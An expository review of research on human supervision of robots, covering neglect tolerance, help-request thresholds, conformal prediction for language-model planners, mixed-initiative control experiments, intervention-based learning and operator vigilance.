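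*Towards Developing Effective Human-Robot Systems* (Crandall, 2003) measured how quickly a robot's performance falls when nobody attends to it. Forty people each completed three ten-minute sessions in which they guided two simulated robots through mazes. When a person finished with one robot, the software kept them from returning to it for a randomly drawn neglect time, during which they attended to the other robot or did two-digit sums. The random draw matters because operators who choose for themselves would probably neglect the robots that were doing well, which would make neglect look harmless.

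Crandall defined performance as how fast the robot was closing the remaining distance to its goal, as a share of its top speed. The simulator calculated this from a map, so it registered a wrong turn whether or not the robot had noticed one. He compared three ways of controlling the robots. (Remote steering needed a different procedure, with short turns at the joystick, because a neglected robot stopped at once.)

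| Control | Sessions | Neglect times tested | Performance of a neglected robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote steering with a joystick | 15 | Not varied | Falls to zero at once |
| One command at a time, such as "turn left at the next junction" | 48 | 5 to 30 seconds | Simple maze: from 60% to 15% in 30 seconds; complex maze: from 42% to almost zero in about 12 seconds |
| A queue of commands on a map | 57 | 10 to 60 seconds | Medium maze: about 40% after 30 seconds; above zero after 60 seconds in every maze |

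The same robot can therefore have very different neglect times in different surroundings. In complex mazes, operators who gave single commands also stayed with each robot longer because they did not trust it to carry out the commands. Shorter neglect times and longer interactions both reduce fan-out. More attention did not always improve performance. In a simple maze with single commands, performance peaked when the operator spent about half her time on a robot, and reducing this to 30% lowered performance only slightly.

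An operator also has to return to the robot before its performance reaches the limit, because performance keeps falling for the first few seconds while she works out where the robot is and what it needs.

The longest neglect time in the study was one minute, so the figures are of little use for predicting how a robot would perform over half an hour. The robots also didn't decide when to call for help, because the software determined when the operator could return. The study's method is more useful than its numbers. It assigned neglect times at random and judged the robot by a record that didn't depend on the robot's own reports. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) later used neglect tolerance to work out how an operator's free time could support several robots.

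### Queues form before the ceiling

Sixteen robots would fill the operator's time exactly if they called one after another at even intervals, but real calls bunch together. The table shows results from a standard queueing model with one operator, where each robot works for an average of 30 minutes and then needs help for an average of 2 minutes, with both times random.

| Robots | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait before help starts |
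|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 25 seconds |
| 8 | 48% | 1.3 minutes |
| 12 | 69% | 2.8 minutes |
| 16 | 86% | 5.4 minutes |

With 16 robots, the average wait for help is more than twice as long as the help itself, even though the operator is idle 14% of the time. Requests sometimes arrive close together, and the operator can't use earlier idle time to handle them. Even with 8 robots, half the ceiling, the average wait is more than a minute.

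Helping a robot probably takes longer in a large fleet. Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into choosing which robot to attend to, recalling its situation, solving its problem and giving the command. They expect the first two to take longer as the number of robots grows. If a call takes 3 minutes instead of 2, the maximum number of robots one operator can handle falls from 16 to 11.

The model also assumes that each robot runs into trouble independently. But a shared cause, such as a failed mobile network or a power cut like the one in San Francisco in December 2025, can make all 16 call at once. The last one then waits 30 minutes while the operator helps the other 15. Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, therefore model a support centre for driverless vehicles whose requests arrive in batches. They treat staffing as a trade-off between the number of agents, the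 reliability of the support and the safety of the vehicles.

*An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) reports a scenario in which remotely driven lorries wait no more than 4 to 10 minutes on average, and treats the delay as a cost that wage savings can partly offset. Treating delay this way seems reasonable for a lorry in a yard, but not for a robot stopped on a level crossing.

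### When a request is worth its cost

Since every request takes up an operator's time and may delay other robots, a designer needs a rule for when a robot should ask. The simplest version uses four quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the robot will fail if it carries on alone.
- *h* is the chance that help prevents the failure.
- *F* is the cost of a failure.
- *A* is the cost of asking.

If the robot carries on, its expected cost is *pF*. If it asks, it pays *A* for certain and still fails when help doesn't work, so its expected cost is *A* + *p*(1 − *h*)*F*. Asking is cheaper when

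*p* × *h* × *F* > *A*

so the robot should ask once *p* exceeds *A*/(*hF*). With *F* = 1000, *A* = 2 and *h* = 0.9, the threshold is 2/900, or about 0.22%. A robot that is 99.7% sure it can cross a road safely should still ask.

If the worst outcome is a detour with a penalty of 20, the threshold rises to 11%. A robot with a single threshold for every decision will therefore ask too often about footpaths or too rarely about roads. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of software agents built on large language models, likewise recommends calibrating decisions separately when their failures differ in severity.

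The penalty for asking, *A*, includes the wait. If each minute of waiting adds 1, the average wait in the 16-robot fleet raises *A* from 2 to 7.4 and the threshold to 0.82%. Robots following the rule therefore take more chances in an understaffed fleet. The company would see fewer requests than with the old threshold and might conclude that it had enough operators.

#### When help does harm

The rule so far assumes that help can only improve matters. But an operator with a poor camera view might tell a robot to abandon a correct plan. Let *w* be the chance that help turns a correct action into a wrong one. This can happen only when the robot would otherwise have succeeded, which has probability 1 − *p*, so the robot should ask when

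*p* × *h* × *F* > *A* + (1 − *p*) × *w* × *F*

Solving for *p* gives a threshold of (*A*/*F* + *w*)/(*h* + *w*). If *w* is just 1%, the threshold in the road example rises from 0.22% to 1.3%, about six times as high. Even if *A* were zero, the robot shouldn't ask when *p* is below 1.1%. When failures are rare, most requests concern actions that would have gone well, so even a low rate of operator error adds up. For a robot that rarely fails, improving the operator's view may help more than shortening the queue.

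### How a robot estimates its chance of failure

The robot needs a value for *p* to apply the rule. Simple alerts avoid estimating *p* by using a fixed sign of trouble, such as the 12 seconds without movement in Jiang and colleagues' rule. Systems that plan with a language model can use the probability the model assigns to each possible action, or ask the model whether it is certain. But language models often give wrong answers with high confidence, so neither method is reliable by itself.

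Another method is to run several models, or one model several times, and treat disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, tried this with 20 different prompts. It worked well at some settings but took 20 times as much computation. In some scenarios none of the 20 answers was right, so agreement doesn't prove that the robot is correct. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, point out that there are several good ways to pick up a cup. A robot can be unsure which to use and still succeed, so disagreement doesn't always mean it needs help.

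*Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Developers can reduce the kind caused by limited data or model capacity, but the kind caused by sensor noise or an ambiguous scene remains however much data they collect. A person can still resolve some of the ambiguity, for example by telling the robot which of two doors she meant.

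The timing of the estimate also matters. Norton, Admoni and colleagues (2022) propose metrics for robots that assess their own proficiency before, during or after a task. If a delivery robot recognises before leaving the depot that it can't handle a route, it can ask for help without blocking anyone's way.

### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns unreliable confidence scores into a rule with a known error rate. Ren and colleagues, at Princeton and Google DeepMind, applied it to robots that plan with a language model. One of their examples is a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. Their method, KnowNo, works as follows:

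1. Developers collect scenarios like those the robot will meet and label the correct action in each. Ren and colleagues used 400.
2. For each scenario, the language model lists four possible actions, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model's probability for each option is its score.
3. The software subtracts the correct option's score from 1. A high result means that the model gave the correct action little weight.
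4. The developers choose an acceptable failure rate ε. The software sorts the *N* results from low to high and takes the one in position (*N* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, as its cut-off *q*. With 400 scenarios and ε = 15%, this is the 341st.
5. In a new scenario, the software keeps every option with a score of at least 1 − *q*. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose, and she stops the robot if none of the options is right.

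Suppose *q* is 0.9, so an option needs a score of at least 0.1 to remain. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both remain and the robot asks. If it gives them 0.93 and 0.04, the robot puts the plastic bowl in the microwave.

The method works because of a simple fact about ranks. If the new scenario comes from the same source as the 400 old ones, its result is equally likely to fall in any of the 401 positions. The chance that it falls in the first 341 is 341/401, or just over 85%, and in all those cases the correct option stays on the list. (In practice Ren and colleagues use a stricter cut-off, so that the promise holds with 99% probability for the particular 400 scenarios they happened to collect.)

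In a task with several steps, each action affects what the robot sees next, so the scenarios are not independent. Ren and colleagues therefore treat the whole task as one example and score it by its worst step.

#### What the guarantee covers

Together, the robot and its human helper will complete at least a fraction 1 − ε of tasks like those in the calibration set. This holds however poor the language model is, because a worse model leaves more options on the list, so the robot asks for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, the robot still met its 85% target for correct plans, but it asked in 86% of scenarios instead of 67%.

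The guarantee does not limit how often the robot asks for help. In an experiment with a target of 75%, a robot arm sorting toy food asked for help in 92% of trials. It completed 74% of the tasks, compared with 38% when it never asked. A simpler rule, which adds options in order of score until their total passes a set level, completed 72% but asked in every trial.

It also depends on several assumptions:

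- New scenarios come from the same distribution as the calibration scenarios. Calibration in summer therefore guarantees nothing about snow.
- The text that the model receives correctly describes what is there.
- The robot can carry out the action it chooses.
- The person answers correctly.

The third assumption did not hold in the experiments. In an office kitchen, a mobile robot with an arm chose a correct plan in 87% of scenarios, above its 85% target, but completed only 76% of the tasks.

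Even when every assumption holds, the guarantee applies only to an average. Suppose 80% of a delivery robot's decisions are easy and it succeeds in 95% of them, while the rest are road crossings and it succeeds in 45%. Its overall success rate is 85%, which meets the target. But the asking rule depends on the chance of failure in the current situation, which is 55% at a crossing.

Very low failure rates also need more data. With 400 scenarios, the basic method can't guarantee a failure rate below 1 in 401, or 0.25%. To reach the 0.22% in the road example, it would have to keep every option, and the robot would ask every time. About 450 scenarios would be enough for the basic guarantee, and about 2,070 for one that holds with 99% probability. Ren and colleagues estimate that labeling 400 single-step scenarios takes 1.5 hours, so labeling 2,070 would take about eight hours. It is harder to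 make sure the scenarios resemble those the robot will meet.

For request-only supervision, the most useful part of the result is its limit on undetected failures. The person stops the robot if several options remain and all are wrong, but if only one option remains and it is wrong, the robot carries it out without telling anyone. Under the assumptions, this happens in at most a fraction ε of tasks. In the experiments on physical robots, ε was 15% or 25%, which may be acceptable for sorting toy food but not for crossing roads.

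#### What work of 2025 and 2026 has added

Yuan and colleagues do not assume that the robot can carry out whatever it chooses. Their robot arm generates ten possible movements, predicts the result of each and describes it in words. A model then compares these descriptions with the instruction to narrow down the options, which include "none of the above". If only one movement remains, the arm carries it out. If several options remain, it asks what the user wants. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over the controls.

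The distinction reduces the work people do because answering a question takes much less effort than taking over. In a cup-moving task, people intervened in 6% of the steps, compared with 10% when a person decided when to step in and 16% when disagreement between models triggered the request. For inserting a block, the figures were 5%, 6% and 26%. But these figures count a whole question as one step, which favours a method that asks questions. The guarantee also now assumes that the descriptions match what the movements would actually do.

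*Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* makes the scores depend on context, since errors are more likely in a cluttered or partly hidden scene. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model for use with conformal prediction. *ENCP* (2026) is closer to mobile robots because it applies conformal prediction to robots that follow route instructions using their cameras.

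The main difficulty is still the assumption about new scenarios. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* notes that this assumption is less plausible when decisions follow one another, as they do on any journey. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot manipulation, still lists uncertainty-triggered intervention among the immature parts of the field.

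### Failures that nobody reports

Whatever method a robot uses, it will miss some of its mistakes. Let *u* be the number of failures the robot doesn't detect per 100,000 km, and let *c* be the share of them that a watching operator catches in time. Request-only supervision leaves all *u* failures uncorrected because no one learns of them, while continuous monitoring leaves *u*(1 − *c*).

In a hypothetical example, an older robot misses 10 of its own failures per 100,000 km, and its operator catches 80% of them. A better robot misses 5, but its operator has so little to do that she catches only 40%.

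| | Operator corrections | Failures left under monitoring | Failures left under request-only supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older robot | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Better robot | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Under monitoring, the better robot gives the worse joint result because it fails half as often but the operator misses three times the share of its failures, 60% instead of 20%. The joint result worsens whenever the share missed grows by a larger factor than the number of failures shrinks. In this example, it would improve if she missed less than 40% of the better robot's failures.

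The share of failures the operator catches could fall for two reasons. Vigilance experiments have shown that people become less watchful when little happens. Developers also tend to fix the obvious failures first, so the remaining ones may be harder to see.

The operator still prevents 2 of the better robot's 5 failures, so monitoring is worthwhile for safety unless her own mistaken corrections cause more than 2 new ones. If a company replaces the watched older robot with the unwatched better one, corrections fall from 8 to none but failures rise from 2 to 5, so a report that counts only interventions would show progress even though failures increased.

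In the model, the operator's chance of catching a failure doesn't depend on why the robot missed it, but in reality both may miss it for the same reason. If mud covers the camera, the robot may fail to detect a kerb, and the operator, who watches the same picture, won't see it either. A second view, such as a camera on the building opposite, could then help more than asking her to concentrate.

Better failure detection, by contrast, raises the intervention count. Suppose the unwatched better robot learned to recognise 3 of its 5 undetected failures and ask for help in time. If help works 90% of the time, those 3 requests would leave 0.3 failures, and total failures would drop from 5 to 2.3. The robot would be almost as safe as the older one with its full-time operator, but its intervention count would rise from zero to 3.

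## Experiments on whether the human or the robot should start the intervention

To study how many mistakes a robot detects and how many a watching operator catches, researchers at the University of Birmingham had people take the same robot over the same course under different rules about who could change control. The robot was a Pioneer-3DX, a wheeled machine with a camera and a laser scanner.

### Remote driving, autonomy and switching

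In *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework* (2016), Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues had 24 people take a simulated robot through an 11 by 13.5 metre maze and back, and got usable data from 23. The participants saw only the robot's camera feed and a map. After passing a training course, everyone did three runs, in varying order. In one run they steered with a joystick throughout. In another they clicked on a destination and the robot drove there by itself. In a third they could switch between the two at any time by pressing a button.

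The researchers disrupted both the robot and the person twice per run. In one part of the maze, they added noise to the laser readings, which degraded the robot's navigation. In another, they gave the person ten cards, each showing two objects that were either the same object rotated or mirror images. The person had to prioritize the cards, because pilot participants who tried to do both tasks had ignored the cards or guessed.

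| Control | Average time | Collisions per run | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote driving | 430 seconds | 2.43 | 47.8 |
| Autonomy | 484 seconds | 0.61 | 35.2 |
| Person switches between them | 414 seconds | 0.57 | 41.4 |

The workload score comes from NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire on which a higher score means a harder task. Switching was the fastest arrangement and caused as few collisions as autonomy. Chiou and colleagues say this is because the robot could drive while the person was busy with the cards, and the person could drive when the laser was noisy. Participants found switching more demanding than autonomy, but also "more fun".

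Whether remote driving scores better than autonomy depends on the time penalty for each collision. The researchers' combined score adds 10 seconds per collision, which gives remote driving 454 and autonomy 490 (lower is better). With any penalty above 30 seconds, autonomy would score better than remote driving. Switching scores best at every penalty because it had the shortest time and the fewest collisions.

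The robot in autonomy mode had no way to ask for help. When it got stuck in a corner, the experimenter told the participant to free it with the joystick. The experiment therefore shows that letting an operator correct the robot works better than forbidding corrections, but it doesn't show how well a robot that asks for help would have done.

### When the software can switch too

Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, gave the software the power to switch as well. A planner with a map of the fixed walls calculates the speed *s*_E at which the robot should be moving towards its goal. The software subtracts the robot's actual speed *s*_R to get the error *e*, then smooths it over time:

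*E*(now) = 0.06 × *e* + 0.94 × *E*(previous)

Each new reading makes up only 6% of the smoothed error, so a brief hesitation has little effect. The largest possible error is 0.1 metres per second. If the robot stops completely after driving perfectly, the smoothed error takes 20 readings to pass the threshold of 0.07.

Chiou and colleagues chose the 0.06 and the 0.07 by replaying the 2016 drives and finding the values that best reproduced when people had switched. In a pilot test, the software switched far too often, so they replaced the fixed threshold with fuzzy logic, which treats an error as more or less "small", "medium" or "large". The new version switched only if the error was large and the robot was not reversing, because a reversing robot is probably backing out of a tight space.

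The software could switch control in either direction, accompanied by an alarm, a spoken message and a notice on the screen. Handing control to the person resembles a help request, except that the person gets control whether or not she is ready for it. The measure compares forward speeds, so a robot driving quickly in the wrong direction might not trigger a switch.

The researchers tested the software first in the simulated maze and then on a real robot.

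| Experiment | Who could switch | Average time | Workload score | Switches per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 16 people | Person only | 419 seconds | 43.6 | 10.4 |
| | Software only | 392 seconds | 28.9 | 3.1 |
| | Both | 374 seconds | 33.2 | 13.6, of which 1.3 by software |
| Real robot, 12 people | Nobody (remote driving) | 366 seconds | 38.9 | None |
| | Person only | 328 seconds | 25.9 | 9.1 |
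| | Both | 350 seconds | 29.9 | 15.1, of which 3.4 by software |

In the simulation, letting both the person and the software switch looks clearly better than leaving it to the person. But the person-only figures came from the same 16 people seven months earlier, so some of the improvement may be practice. The software's 1.3 switches per run also seem unlikely to account for a 44-second reduction, especially as it made none for four of the participants. The software may also have helped by letting people concentrate on the cards. One participant said that "even if I completely neglect the robot, at least it will do something meaningful".

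The comparison between software-only and shared switching is cleaner, because participants did both in the same experiment and in varying order. Letting the person switch as well saved 18 seconds. It also raised the number of switches from about 3 to almost 14, which suggests that many of the person's switches were unnecessary. People who had switched often seven months earlier tended to do so again (correlation 0.85), so an intervention rate depends partly on the operator's habits.

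### Fights over control

In the test on a real robot, 12 operators searched a corridor and some offices for hazard signs and stuffed animals, with a meerkat representing a living victim and a teddy bear a dead one. After leaving each search area, they had to sketch on a floor plan what they had found. An unmapped box narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces disturbed the laser, and one office had weak Wi-Fi. Eight of the 12 had taken part before, but practice was less of a problem this time because everyone did all the conditions in the same experiment.

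Switching by the person was significantly faster than remote driving. The average time for shared switching was between the two and did not differ significantly from either.

Chiou and colleagues attribute the disappointing result to conflicts over control. Some operators drove closer to a sign to read it, and others drove slowly through the narrowed doorway. In both cases, the software detected too little progress towards the goal and switched to autonomy, and the operator, still manoeuvring, switched back. A built-in pause of a couple of seconds after every switch did not prevent this.

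The switch counts are consistent with this explanation. People made 9.1 switches per run when only they could switch and about 11.7 when the software could too, as they would if they kept taking control back. Runs in which the software switched more often also took longer. These conflicts over control may have slowed people down, or the software may have stepped in more often for people who were already struggling, and the experiment can't separate the two.

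The conflicts over control arose because the software was still measuring progress towards the centre of the office after the operator had decided to look at a sign. Chiou and colleagues suggest software that predicts the operator's intent, explains why it switches control, and negotiates with the operator, so that either could refuse a handover halfway through a manoeuvre. A robot that only asks for help would not seize control at a bad moment, but someone would have to respond to its requests.

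### Joint initiative without a takeover

*Human-Robot Interaction via a Joint-Initiative Supervised Autonomy (JISA) Framework* (Sidaoui, Daher and Asmar, 2021) proposes that the robot do the whole task and ask for help when its confidence drops. The person may also correct it at any time without being asked, but never takes over the task. The person has to monitor the robot continuously as well as answer its requests, so they aren't free to do something else.

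They applied it to a robot that builds a map while working out its own position on it. The software keeps many guesses about where the robot is and gives each a weight *w* according to how well it fits the laser readings. It then calculates

*N*_eff = 1 / (sum of all *w*²)

With 50 equally good guesses, each weight is 1/50 and *N*_eff is 50. If one guess has all the weight, *N*_eff is 1. When *N*_eff drops below a threshold, the robot stops and asks the person to approve or correct its position.

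Without help, 57.4% of the maps from 54 runs were usable. With help, all of them were, but apparently from only three runs, which used the settings that had given the worst maps before. The operator changed the robot's position in 9.5% of the requests and confirmed that it was right in the rest.

The robot's laser scanned at a fixed height and missed a table top above that plane, so the robot had no indication of an error and could not ask for help. The person wore a headset that overlaid the map on the real room, saw that the table was missing, and drew it in. In another test, she corrected a map where the headset's own sensors had failed to detect glass walls.

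The only direct comparison between joint initiative and requests alone used jigsaw puzzles. A program assembled square pieces by matching the colours along their edges, and asked for help before joining pieces with little texture, where false matches are common. It didn't ask about richly patterned pieces, although it sometimes misplaced those. On four puzzles, the pictures were better when a person could act at any time than when she could only answer requests, because she could remove pieces the program had misplaced without asking. Sidaoui and colleagues show these results as images and give no scores for the request-only runs. Mistakes in a jigsaw can also wait to be corrected, unlike those of a robot in traffic.

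### Novices, experts and the robot left alone

A person who can step in at any time still has to choose a good moment. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) tested how experience affects that choice. They recruited 11 novices, 11 people with some knowledge of robotics or AI, and 5 experienced operators. Each watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels and could help it once per tunnel by placing a waypoint. Placing the waypoint ended the run, and the researchers later continued the simulation to measure how much ground the robot would have covered.

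Everyone saw the same recorded drive until they intervened, so differences in timing came from the participants. Novices intervened significantly earlier than both other groups. They reacted to obvious signs, such as a robot that had stopped or was close to a wall, while the others gave the robot longer to free itself. Even one experienced participant thought afterwards that they had intervened too soon and that the robot would probably have recovered. An impatient operator would therefore intervene more often than a patient one with the same robot.

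Waiting seems to have led to better help, or at least was associated with it. The robot covered more ground after interventions by the intermediate and experienced groups than after novices' interventions or on its own. Novices' interventions did not differ significantly from leaving the robot alone, and some made things worse. Novices were still as confident as the experienced operators, and the intermediate group was the least confident, though only 19 of the 27 participants answered that question. The comparison with the robot alone is weaker than it looks, because the degrees of freedom in the analysis suggest that the robot made only one unaided run in each tunnel.

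The third tunnel, where the robot did better alone than with human help, is the most interesting for request-only supervision. The robot drove without serious trouble until late in the run, when it turned into a long tunnel it had already explored and ignored a short one it hadn't. Because it was moving normally, nothing looked wrong, and only a few participants noticed and corrected the mistake. Each run ended at the first intervention, so participants who had stepped in earlier never reached that point.

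Most participants preferred the robot to ask for help. Novices seemed especially keen on this, although the effect of expertise was not significant. But with only a simple alert for when it was stuck, the robot would probably not have asked for help in the third tunnel.

Real search missions also had mixed results. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) compared human-robot teams with fully autonomous robots in 16 missions adapted from the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US competition for robots that explore underground. According to Jiang and colleagues' summary, operators helped when they redirected robots to cover the ground better or guided them over difficult terrain, but at other times their interventions were unnecessary or harmful. All the operators were experts, so expertise does not eliminate needless interventions, although the tunnel study suggests it reduces them.

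### Human-gated and robot-gated learning

Robots can also learn from interventions. A robot that learns only by copying recorded demonstrations makes small errors, which lead it into situations the demonstrations didn't cover, where it makes larger errors. A person who corrects the robot while it is working shows it what to do in those situations.

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, describe the arrangement with a gating function *g*, the probability that the person has control at a given moment:

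chance of an action = *g* × (chance that the person would choose it) + (1 − *g*) × (chance that the robot would choose it)

The person sets *g* in human-gated learning, and software sets it in robot-gated learning. HG-DAgger, an early human-gated method from 2019, adds the person's corrections to the examples the robot learns to imitate. An early robot-gated method is a 2020 framework by Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes. According to Chiou and colleagues, it learns to choose between levels of autonomy to minimize human interventions, such as recovering the robot after a failure.

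Whether the human or the robot starts the intervention affects what the robot can learn. In robot-gated learning, where the robot's software decides when to ask for help, mistakes that the software misses go uncorrected and may persist through training.

#### When people take over

Human-gated methods depend on people taking over at useful moments and then acting well. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested both assumptions with eight people familiar with controlling robots remotely. Each supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks that involved picking up, placing or assembling objects. The tasks involved manipulation rather than navigation, but the data set is one of the few that record both when people took over and how good each correction was.

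The researchers trained a reference program to do each task well and used it to judge the actions. It estimates *V*(*s*), the value of a situation *s*, which is higher when the robot is closer to finishing. Progress over the last *k* steps is the current value minus the value *k* steps ago.

People took over after the robot's recent progress had levelled off or reversed. The robot's actions at those moments were about as good as when people didn't take over. The data therefore did not support the assumption, made in many earlier simulations, that people step in when the robot's current action is bad.

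Lack of progress is still only a rough predictor of when people intervene. A model based on it identified 61% of interventions in unseen data, but people intervened at only 17.5% of the moments it flagged. Random selection scored 8.4% on both measures. The study's procedure also had people step in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress, so the finding may partly reflect the instructions.

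The finding fits the novices in the tunnels, who reacted when the robot stalled. It also suggests a problem with relying on a person to back up a simple alert. The alert and the Birmingham software both check for lack of progress, and if people mostly react to the same sign, they will catch and miss many of the same problems. This fits the third tunnel, where few people noticed the wrong turn.

#### How good the corrections are

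The corrections were often poor. The reference program estimated that after a person's action during a takeover, the robot needed 3.16 times as many steps to finish as it would have after the best action. The figure was 1.91 when people demonstrated a whole task from the start. In 30% of the takeovers, the robot ended up further from its goal than when the person took control. The person's action was better than the robot's own in 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant.

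Some of this may come from the set-up. People moved the arm with a three-dimensional mouse that could change its position and open or close the gripper, but not rotate it. The reference program also gives lower scores to sound alternatives, such as grasping an object from the other side. Sending a delivery robot back to the right street is probably easier. Still, these results suggest that the 1% rate of harmful help assumed in the model of when to ask is optimistic for difficult manual control.

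Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore designed a learning method, also called Q-OIL, that treats corrections as hints. The robot gets a small bonus for the steps a person took during an intervention, which encourages it to explore in that direction. The method calculates this bonus separately from the long-term value of each situation, because otherwise some of the credit would spread back to the mistakes that made the person step in. When four people supervised training on two simulated tasks, Q-OIL succeeded more often than HG-DAgger, which relied too heavily on copying imperfect corrections. Imitation was competitive when the corrections were simulated and perfect.

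### Frequent problems and rare emergencies

These studies work well for measuring efficiency and timing because they produce many interventions quickly. The 2016 maze had four planned difficulties in a run of about seven minutes. Every tunnel had a planned failure. In the manipulation study, people were in control for about a fifth of the recorded steps because the robot was still learning. With so many events, a dozen or two participants are enough to show that one arrangement is faster than another or that novices act sooner.

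Studying rare emergencies takes far more observation. If nothing happens in *T* hours, the highest plausible rate, with 95% confidence, is about 3/*T* per hour by a standard statistical rule. The 36 runs with the real robot in Birmingham total about 3.5 hours. Even if none of them included a serious accident, the true rate could be as high as one every 70 minutes. To show that it is below one per 1,000 hours, researchers would need 3,000 hours without a serious accident, or roughly 860 repeats of the whole experiment.

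More repeats would not solve the problem of alertness, because participants who meet a difficulty every couple of minutes have every reason to keep watching. Vigilance experiments show that their reactions can't stand in for those of someone who has seen nothing go wrong for hours. The difficulties were also ones that the person could deal with. Chiou and colleagues argue that software that can switch by itself would be valuable if the radio link failed or the operator were suddenly incapacitated, but neither of their experiments included such an event.

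## Experiments on operators who rarely have to act

An operator whose robot goes wrong only once a month gets little practice and has little reason to keep watching. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at their remaining tasks just as those tasks become harder. She wrote about process plants and aircraft, but most of her points apply to robots too.

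### Bainbridge's argument

Designers who see the operator as unreliable try to automate her work. They leave her the tasks they can't work out how to automate, which often means handling abnormal situations. She then has to do the hardest part of the job without the easier work that used to keep her in practice.

Controlling a process by hand is a skill that fades without use. An experienced plant operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. After a long period of monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. She may also be unable to tell whether a fault in the plant or her corrections are causing the swings.

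Knowledge fades too, because people best recall what they use often. They learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge mentions a concern that automated plants were relying on former manual operators to monitor them, and that later generations would never have had that practice.

An operator also needs to know what is happening now. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over suddenly must make decisions with very little information, and needs more skill than average because something has usually gone wrong by then.

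An operator can't check a computer's decisions as it makes them if it works faster than she does and takes more factors into account. She can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, and it is unclear how she could do even that if the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough.

Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the most investment in operator training. So a falling intervention rate could be a reason to spend more on operators, although a company might well use it to justify employing fewer.

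The argument is weaker for machines that can stop safely. Bainbridge herself recommends automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, and the difficulties are greatest when a process has to keep running, as with an aircraft in flight.

### How attention falls during a watch

Bainbridge also cites experiments on vigilance, the ability to stay alert for infrequent events. She overstates their results when she concludes that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens.

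During the Second World War, British aircrews searching the Bay of Biscay for submarines by radar missed more signals the longer they watched, even though they were well trained and had good reason to try hard. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his Clock Test, people watched a pointer move in single steps and had to report occasional double steps. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half-hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. In many later experiments, the decline was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

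The decline can occur even when people see signals as well as before. Signal detection theory separates an observer's sensitivity (*d*′), which is how well she can tell a signal from ordinary events, from her criterion (*β*), which is how much evidence she wants before reporting one. In many vigilance experiments, *β* rose but *d*′ did not fall. The National Academies suggest that people learn how rare the signals are and become more reluctant to report them. Sensitivity seems to fall only in very demanding tasks, such as detecting faint signals or monitoring a rapid stream of events.

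Some reluctance to step in is reasonable for a robot's operator. Suppose a swerve is 20 times as likely when the robot is failing as when it is working properly. A swerve would then mean a 95% chance of failure if the robot were failing half the time, but only a 2% chance if it were failing 1 time in 1,000. In the second case, the swerve probably has a harmless cause, such as a puddle. She should still step in if the robot is crossing a road, because 2% is above the threshold of 0.22% given by the costs used earlier for deciding when to ask for help, and above the 1.3% that applies if help does harm 1% of the time.

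The effect of watching several screens is less clear. In one experiment described by the National Academies, people who watched three displays began to miss more signals almost immediately. In others, people watched 6 to 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed signals throughout. The number of robots on a screen therefore doesn't by itself predict how quickly an operator's attention will fade.

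### Why people miss rare failures

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they haven't been watching for long. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), 12 people searched images in an artificial baggage-screening task. They missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

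Even so, fewer targets meant fewer misses overall. In 1,000 images, these rates give 35 missed targets at 50% prevalence and 3 at 1%, because the share missed rose about fourfold while targets became 50 times as rare. Wolfe and colleagues' results differ from the earlier example of undetected failures, in which the share missed grew faster than the number of failures shrank.

In a game with 78 kinds of illegal item, players spotted 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of targets from the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. At those detection rates, players would miss an item 80 times in 100,000 searches if it appeared exactly 1% of the time, and about 110 times if it appeared exactly 0.15% of the time. Many of the rarest items appeared less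 often than that, so players may still have missed them fewer times in total. But rarity could reduce the number of misses much less when a failure is one unusual kind among many.

Fleck (2007) gives a less worrying explanation of the low-prevalence effect. People who seldom find a target get used to answering "no" quickly, and often realise a moment later that one was there. They could catch such mistakes if they were allowed to correct their last answer. An operator who has a few seconds to change her mind might therefore do better than the basic experiments suggest.

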